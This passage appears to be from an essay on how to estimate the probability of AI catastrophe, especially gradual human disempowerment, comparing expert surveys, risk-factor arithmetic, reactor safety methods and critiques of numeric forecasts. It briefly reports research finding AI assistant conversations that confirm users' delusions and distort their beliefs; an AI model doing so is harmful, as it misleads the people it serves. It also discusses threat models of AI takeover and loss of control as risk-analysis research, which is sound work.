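The experts' 10% estimate of AI catastrophe is conditional on rapid progress, so it is not their overall estimate. Calculating one would require multiplying the estimate for each scenario by that scenario's probability and adding the results. The panel seems to have provided these probabilities in its first wave. In 2025 the institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

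Critics on an online forum noticed in November 2025 that the experts had been estimating percentages of the panel, not those chances. The question asked what percentage would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for the state of AI. Someone 51% sure that 30% of the panel would choose the slow scenario and someone 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. One critic compared this to an election forecast, where a candidate's expected share of the vote, say 55%, is different from the candidate's chance of winning.

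The question is harder to answer for someone who sees a 51% chance of an explosion in AI progress that nobody could dispute and a 49% chance of hardly any progress. The most likely share of votes for the rapid scenario is then 100%, but the expected share is about 51%, and the question didn't make clear which to report.

A researcher who worked on the panel first defended the wording as intersubjective resolution, in which the panel's later opinion settles the question. This let the institute reward accurate answers about something as vague as the general level of progress. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report, which now describes the 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

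Some critics also objected that the list had no option for progress slower than the slow scenario, in which AI can do about half of the day-long software jobs that freelancers take on. The researcher replied that some people thought AI had already reached that level. Two people could therefore give the same answer while picturing very different futures.

An organiser who wanted to score forecasts of gradual disempowerment might well use the same method and ask what share of a panel in 2040 will say that people have lost much of their influence. The question would have a date and a clear answer, but forecasters would be predicting the panel's opinion. By 2040 the panel's members might rely on AI systems for much of their news and analysis. If so, their opinion would be poor evidence of how much influence people had kept.

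## Attempts to put numbers on diffuse risks, and the case against trying

Tournament organisers leave out slow losses of influence partly because they have no good way to score forecasts of them. But people can estimate a risk without being able to score the estimate, and analysts already have methods for dangers that have no single cause or that nobody has fully described. Although nobody designed these methods for gradual disempowerment, trying them on it is a way to find out whether diffuse risks can't be quantified or just haven't been.

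### Taking a background condition away

Toby Ord's table in *The Precipice* has no line for war between great powers, but he does put a number on it. He treats it as a *risk factor*, a condition that raises the chance of existential catastrophe, often by making other dangers worse. He asks how much of the total risk would disappear if the condition were absent. His guess is that about a tenth of the century's existential risk would go if we knew that the great powers wouldn't fight one another. He puts the total at 1 in 6, so the contribution of war is

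1/6 × 1/10 ≈ 1.7%.

That is about 17 times the 0.1% he gives to nuclear war in the table. War would do most of this damage indirectly, for example by speeding up the development of engineered pathogens or dangerous AI. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a separate guess of between 0.05% and 2% for the chance of an existential catastrophe caused directly by war in the next century.

A forecaster could also estimate how much the loss of human influence adds to existential risk. They would estimate the total chance of existential catastrophe, estimate it again on the assumption that people keep as much say over their economies and governments as they have now, and subtract. If the estimates were 15% and 12%, losing influence would account for three percentage points, and the forecaster wouldn't need to specify which firm or parliament failed first.

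The subtraction doesn't isolate the effect of peace. If you learned that the great powers would stay at peace, you would also learn that their governments were fairly cautious and cooperative, which would be good news about AI and pandemics whether or not war was ever likely. Some of Ord's tenth therefore reflects that caution rather than peace itself. The size of the reduction depends on how broadly the factor is defined. Humanity's failure to take existential risk seriously might account for nearly the whole total, but only because it covers almost everything. The reductions for different factors also overlap, as they did for the three developments in the earlier example.

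The concept of a risk factor suits Kasirzadeh's account better than that of Kulveit and colleagues, because her scenario ends in a collapse that an ordinary estimate of total risk would include. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require a collapse. If an estimate of total risk covers only takeover and extinction, removing gradual disempowerment might barely change it.

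### Allowing for a flawed argument

Another method starts from an existing estimate and asks how far to trust it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

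A report might put the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, then the chance of disaster is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is a low estimate. One statistical model implies that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

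Ord and colleagues say the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, giving the example of a rise from 10% to 10.001%. But this assumes that the argument has only a small chance of being wrong, and few people would be 99.9% sure of a six-step argument about the future of AI. The table applies the formula to a 5% estimate like Carlsmith's, with illustrative values for the other terms.

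| Chance that the argument is sound | If catastrophe is 1% likely when it is unsound | If 5% likely | If 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.6% | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 3.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% |

The correction moves the estimate towards whatever the estimator would believe without the argument. It raises the very low figures that interested Ord and colleagues, because almost any alternative was higher, but it could raise or lower a 5% estimate.

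An argument can also be sound but incomplete, which matters more for diffuse risks. Ord and colleagues count an argument as sound if its theory and model are adequate and its calculations are correct. Carlsmith's argument could meet all three conditions and still omit gradual disempowerment. In that case, P(X | A) would be above 5% if X meant any existential catastrophe from AI.

Ord and colleagues recommend looking for a second, independent argument, because two arguments are less likely to both be flawed than one is. The survival stories of Cappelen and his co-authors would not provide an independent check on Carlsmith's chain if people picture hostile machines each time, because both estimates would then miss the same risks. Ord and colleagues' formula allows for a flawed argument, but P(X | not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is still a guess, much like the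 numbers for Ord's catch-all categories.

### How reactor engineers dealt with shared causes

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem fifty years ago, with better data. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT nuclear engineer, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. He proposed to work out how thousands of components might fail in combination and add up the probabilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation in 1975, published the result that October.

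Conventional safety analysis had required enough backup equipment and then ignored the possibility that all of it would fail. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) treated every failure as possible and gave it a probability. It used *event trees*, diagrams that start with one fault and branch into the sequences of events that could follow.

Backup equipment makes this arithmetic easy to get wrong. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands, independently, both will fail about once in a million demands. But if a tenth of the failures come from something that disables both pumps, such as a flood or a maintenance error, both will fail about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. The study had an appendix on these common-mode failures, with what it called bounding techniques. Such techniques set upper and lower limits on a probability that nobody can calculate. The pumps can't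 fail together more often than one of them fails, so the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. If one pump's failure never makes the other less likely to fail, the lower limit is 1 in a million.

The same idea applies to society. If widespread automation and a captured government each have a 20% chance, and neither makes the other less likely, the chance of both is between 4% and 20%. That range is wide, but giving it is more honest than giving 4%, which assumes the two are unrelated.

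In September 1978 a panel chaired by the physicist H. W. Lewis submitted its *Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) to the NRC. According to the NRC, the panel could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed that their error bounds were, in general, greatly understated. Lewis gave the same judgement on the American television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, but praised the method. The panel also concluded that the study's Executive Summary had lent itself to misuse in public debate about reactors. People now misuse headline figures for AI in a similar way when they quote them without their definitions.

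A comparison by the contractor Science Applications, Inc., based on the electricity industry's own reviews, found that the study's average risk figure was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were 13 times too narrow. Critics therefore agreed that the study understated its uncertainty, even though they disagreed about the risk figure.

The NRC withdrew part of its support for the study in 1979. According to the American Nuclear Society, the study later regained credibility because it had identified the kind of weaknesses that led to that year's accident at Three Mile Island. Its list of ways a plant could fail proved more useful than its estimate of the total risk.

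Engineers still leave some risks out of their estimates, but they state which ones. EDF Energy gives the chance of core damage in the UK version of its EPR reactor as 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ per year of operation, or about once in 1.4 million years, and states that this excludes earthquakes. *WASH-1400*, a history that Bartel (2016) wrote for the NRC, describes using such probabilities alongside engineers' qualitative judgement. People who estimate AI risk could start stating their exclusions now, but they have no equivalent of the data on pump failures, because no society has yet lost its influence to AI.

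### Asking experts about structural harms

Without data, some researchers have asked people to rate structural harms alongside other harms. For *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Kilian, Ventura and Bailey asked AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online forums to rate 47 conditions that might shape the future of AI, such as a fast or slow transition to powerful systems. They received 42 sets of ratings for impact and 79 for likelihood. The conditions included three candidates for the main type of risk. The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

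| Main type of risk | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as cyber-attacks and disinformation | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Failures of AI systems given more control over decisions | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Structural: subtle changes to how society works, and values that decline as AI takes over decisions | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Respondents rated each condition by itself, so the likelihood scores add up to 1.97 even though only one type of risk can be the main one. The score of 0.61 therefore doesn't represent a 61% chance of structural catastrophe. Respondents considered structural risk about as likely as misuse to dominate but less damaging, though with 42 people rating impact, the difference in damage may not be meaningful.

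The definitions of "failures" and "structural" also overlap. Both begin with people handing decisions to AI, so a respondent worried about that could have raised either score. Kilian and colleagues suggest that fewer people completed the impact ratings because they found the questions hard to answer with confidence. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) later gave structural risk its own framework, treating it as emerging from whole systems rather than from a failure or an abuser.

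A much larger study by MIT researchers in June 2026 asked for probabilities through a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone else's. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that 272 people from 37 countries judged 24 types of AI risk up to 2030, and that 18 of these received at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts divided their probability for each risk among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They expected less severe harm with practical precautions, but catastrophic harm from inequality and unemployment remained a concern, along with harm from weapons and cyber-attacks.

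So experts will give a slow economic harm a sizeable probability when a form asks for one, as the panel did when it used a democracy index. But the form itself may have produced some of the 10%. With five levels of severity, the drift towards equal shares would pull answers towards 20%, so an expert with hardly any opinion might put 10% on the top level. "Catastrophic" also doesn't mean existential here, because MIT FutureTech's severity scale defines levels of damage to things like democratic norms and privacy, and people can recover from a great deal of damage to either.

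The online post *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes* puts recovery into the calculation. Its writers criticise Carlsmith's method for covering one category of risk. They try to sort every AGI-related catastrophe into categories that don't overlap and leave nothing out, estimate each, estimate the chance of recovering from it, and add up the rest. With invented figures for three categories, this might give

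10% × 50% (takeover) + 20% × 10% (war) + 10% × 40% (gradual loss of influence) = 11%.

Estimating risk by category includes gradual disempowerment in the total without requiring a chain of steps that leads to it. But forecasters have to describe a category before they can estimate its probability, and a slow loss of human influence that ends in war could fit two categories.

### Measuring influence itself

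All these methods ask people for opinions. Kulveit and colleagues instead propose tracking human influence directly. For the economy, they suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the share of widely consumed content that people create. For politics, one proposal is to measure the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law. Each measure could mislead; laws, for example, were growing more complicated long before AI.

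A falling measure wouldn't be a probability of catastrophe either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* helps to show what is missing. It describes effective human agency on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), and counts a low score as permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic way to restore their influence. So

P(permanent disempowerment) = P(influence falls very low) × P(no way back, given that it has).

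If these were 20% and 25%, the answer would be 5%. The proposed measures could eventually help estimate the 20%, but would be of little help with the 25%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also leaves open how influence is divided among people, so a country run by ten people might score the same as one where everybody has a small say. Designing the measures would therefore reopen earlier disputes over whether rule by a small elite counts as gradual disempowerment.

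The largest empirical study of disempowerment so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), concerns individuals. The researchers, who included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud from the *Gradual Disempowerment* team, analysed 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and the AI assistant Claude from a week in December 2025. They counted people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they had false beliefs, made value judgements that weren't truly their own, or acted against their own values. A language model rated each conversation for its potential to cause such disempowerment, and on a test set its ratings were within one severity level of people's ratings more than 95% of the time.

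Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% for software development. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with such potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average, which is the more worrying result because companies train assistants partly on what users like.

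Sharma and colleagues chose this kind of disempowerment because they could study it in a single transcript, and they say Kulveit's scenario is more structural and permanent. A citizen with accurate beliefs and authentic values would count as empowered under their definition even if no employer or government needed them any more. They suggest one link between the two, which their data don't test. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people on those teams stop acting on their own values, important work could drift away from human values before AI replaces anyone.

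### The case against giving a number at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to most of these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasters can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. Induction needs a record of similar events, and human extinction from AI has none. Deduction needs a reliable model, such as the physics scientists use to estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts from the many small ones they have observed. Subjective judgement needs neither, but they say it produces "feelings dressed up as numbers".

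A good track record doesn't help, because Brier scores reveal little about forecasts of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better Brier score. They also suspect that people who enter AI safety or forecasting tend to have high estimates already, and then see little evidence that would change them.

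They object to basing public policy on such figures. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they can examine, and a guess doesn't provide one. By this reasoning, a figure for gradual disempowerment would make matters worse by making another guess look like a measurement. Their argument is even stronger against estimates of *permanent* disempowerment, which has no agreed definition.

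However, Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting AI milestones, and of forecasts about labour markets or military spending on AI, which they consider harder to define but more useful. Those are close to the early signs of gradual disempowerment. On their view, forecasters should predict whether firms will still need workers in 2035, but not whether humanity will ever recover its influence. That seems sensible, and it gives forecasters more to work with on diffuse risks than on takeover, which has fewer early signs to measure.

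Readers of the essay also raised objections. One pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Another thought their case didn't go far enough, because policymakers need to know what an intervention would change, which means comparing the world with and without it. That is easy enough for asteroids, but for AI there is no obvious version of the world without safety work to compare against, because companies make their products controllable in order to sell them. Ord's method for risk factors has the same difficulty, since it requires the estimator to imagine the world with one condition removed.

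*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers a more basic reply. It argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and drawn from experts' qualitative judgements, and that there is no alternative to using them where doing nothing is itself a choice. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without any large statistical trials. This argument supports using rough numbers for decisions that have to be made now, but is weaker support for publishing one for a process that might take a century.

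Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, defends putting numbers on these risks. He told 80,000 Hours that policymakers who debate them already assume they are large enough to matter, but rarely say what probability they are starting from. Once there is a reference set of probabilities, others can say that it is too high or too low and explain why. He compares this to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. He concedes that researchers don't know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events, and that a policymaker may reasonably prefer an analyst's account of the mechanisms to an unexplained number from strangers.

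The disagreement over gradual disempowerment supports Karger's view. Comparing the two published ratios, a tenth and four times, showed that their writers had grouped the risks differently, which would have been hard to notice if both had written "a serious risk". The inflation comparison is less apt. Economists can check their forecasts against monthly inflation figures, but nobody publishes an index of human influence against which to check estimates of disempowerment.

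### Choosing a method for a many-sided harm

Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of existential hazard and rated the methods behind them. Every source they found on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. These are their ratings for the methods most relevant here.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
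| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaged expert opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Structured discussion among experts, such as Delphi | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. It can represent shared causes and partial dependence, which fault trees handle badly, so it seems well suited to gradual disempowerment, but it requires many judgements. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs 2³ = 8 probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. When there is little evidence, the answer also depends heavily on the starting probabilities the modeller chose. Beard, Rowe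 and Fox knew of no direct use of these networks to study existential risk.

In their standard form the networks also can't contain loops, such as the one between automation and lobbying that made a chain of premises unworkable. Giving each variable a separate copy for every year would solve this, but would again multiply the number of judgements needed. A network with a handful of variables might be worth building, mainly to show people which link they disagree about.

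Structured discussion is more practical, and the MIT survey has since used it on a large scale. It lets specialists in labour markets, politics and AI correct one another, although a group can also talk itself into a mistaken view. Beard, Rowe and Fox want experts to share their reasoning and uncertainty, and recommend following the UN's climate panel, which rates how likely something is separately from how confident it is in that judgement. An estimate for gradual disempowerment of "about 10%, with very low confidence" would address part of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about false precision, provided people quoted the confidence level along with the number.

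Even careful methods can produce very different estimates. Two teams used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. They had to estimate only two steps, a laboratory infection and a failure of containment, while gradual disempowerment involves many more.

### Does a risk need a number to get attention?

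Climate policy shows that governments can respond to a diffuse risk without an agreed probability of catastrophe, which weakens the argument that a bad number might be better than none. Under the United Nations climate convention, adopted in 1992, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible damage. At the time they had projections of warming, but no accepted figure for the chance of catastrophe. The comparison has limits, because the convention did not commit them to much and they did have measurements of rising carbon dioxide.

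War between great powers is another case, though a war is much easier to see than a slow loss of influence. 80,000 Hours says that thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks work on it. Their interest plainly doesn't depend on 80,000 Hours' own estimate of the direct existential risk, which spans a factor of 40.

A clear story can also take the place of a probability estimate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international legal obligation to regulate AI, while accepting that the danger is difficult to determine precisely. It describes people creating something more powerful than themselves and losing control of it, a danger that is easy to grasp without a percentage. Gradual disempowerment has no widely known story, and most accounts of it give no probability.

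*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a different reason for neglect. In its scenario, governments rush to give emergency relief when part of the economy visibly collapses but do not respond as people slowly lose their place in that economy. The scenario is imagined and so is not evidence, but climate change and war both fit the idea that people respond to what they can see. If that idea is right, regularly publishing a measure of how much firms and governments still depend on people would probably do more to address gradual disempowerment than another estimate of its probability.
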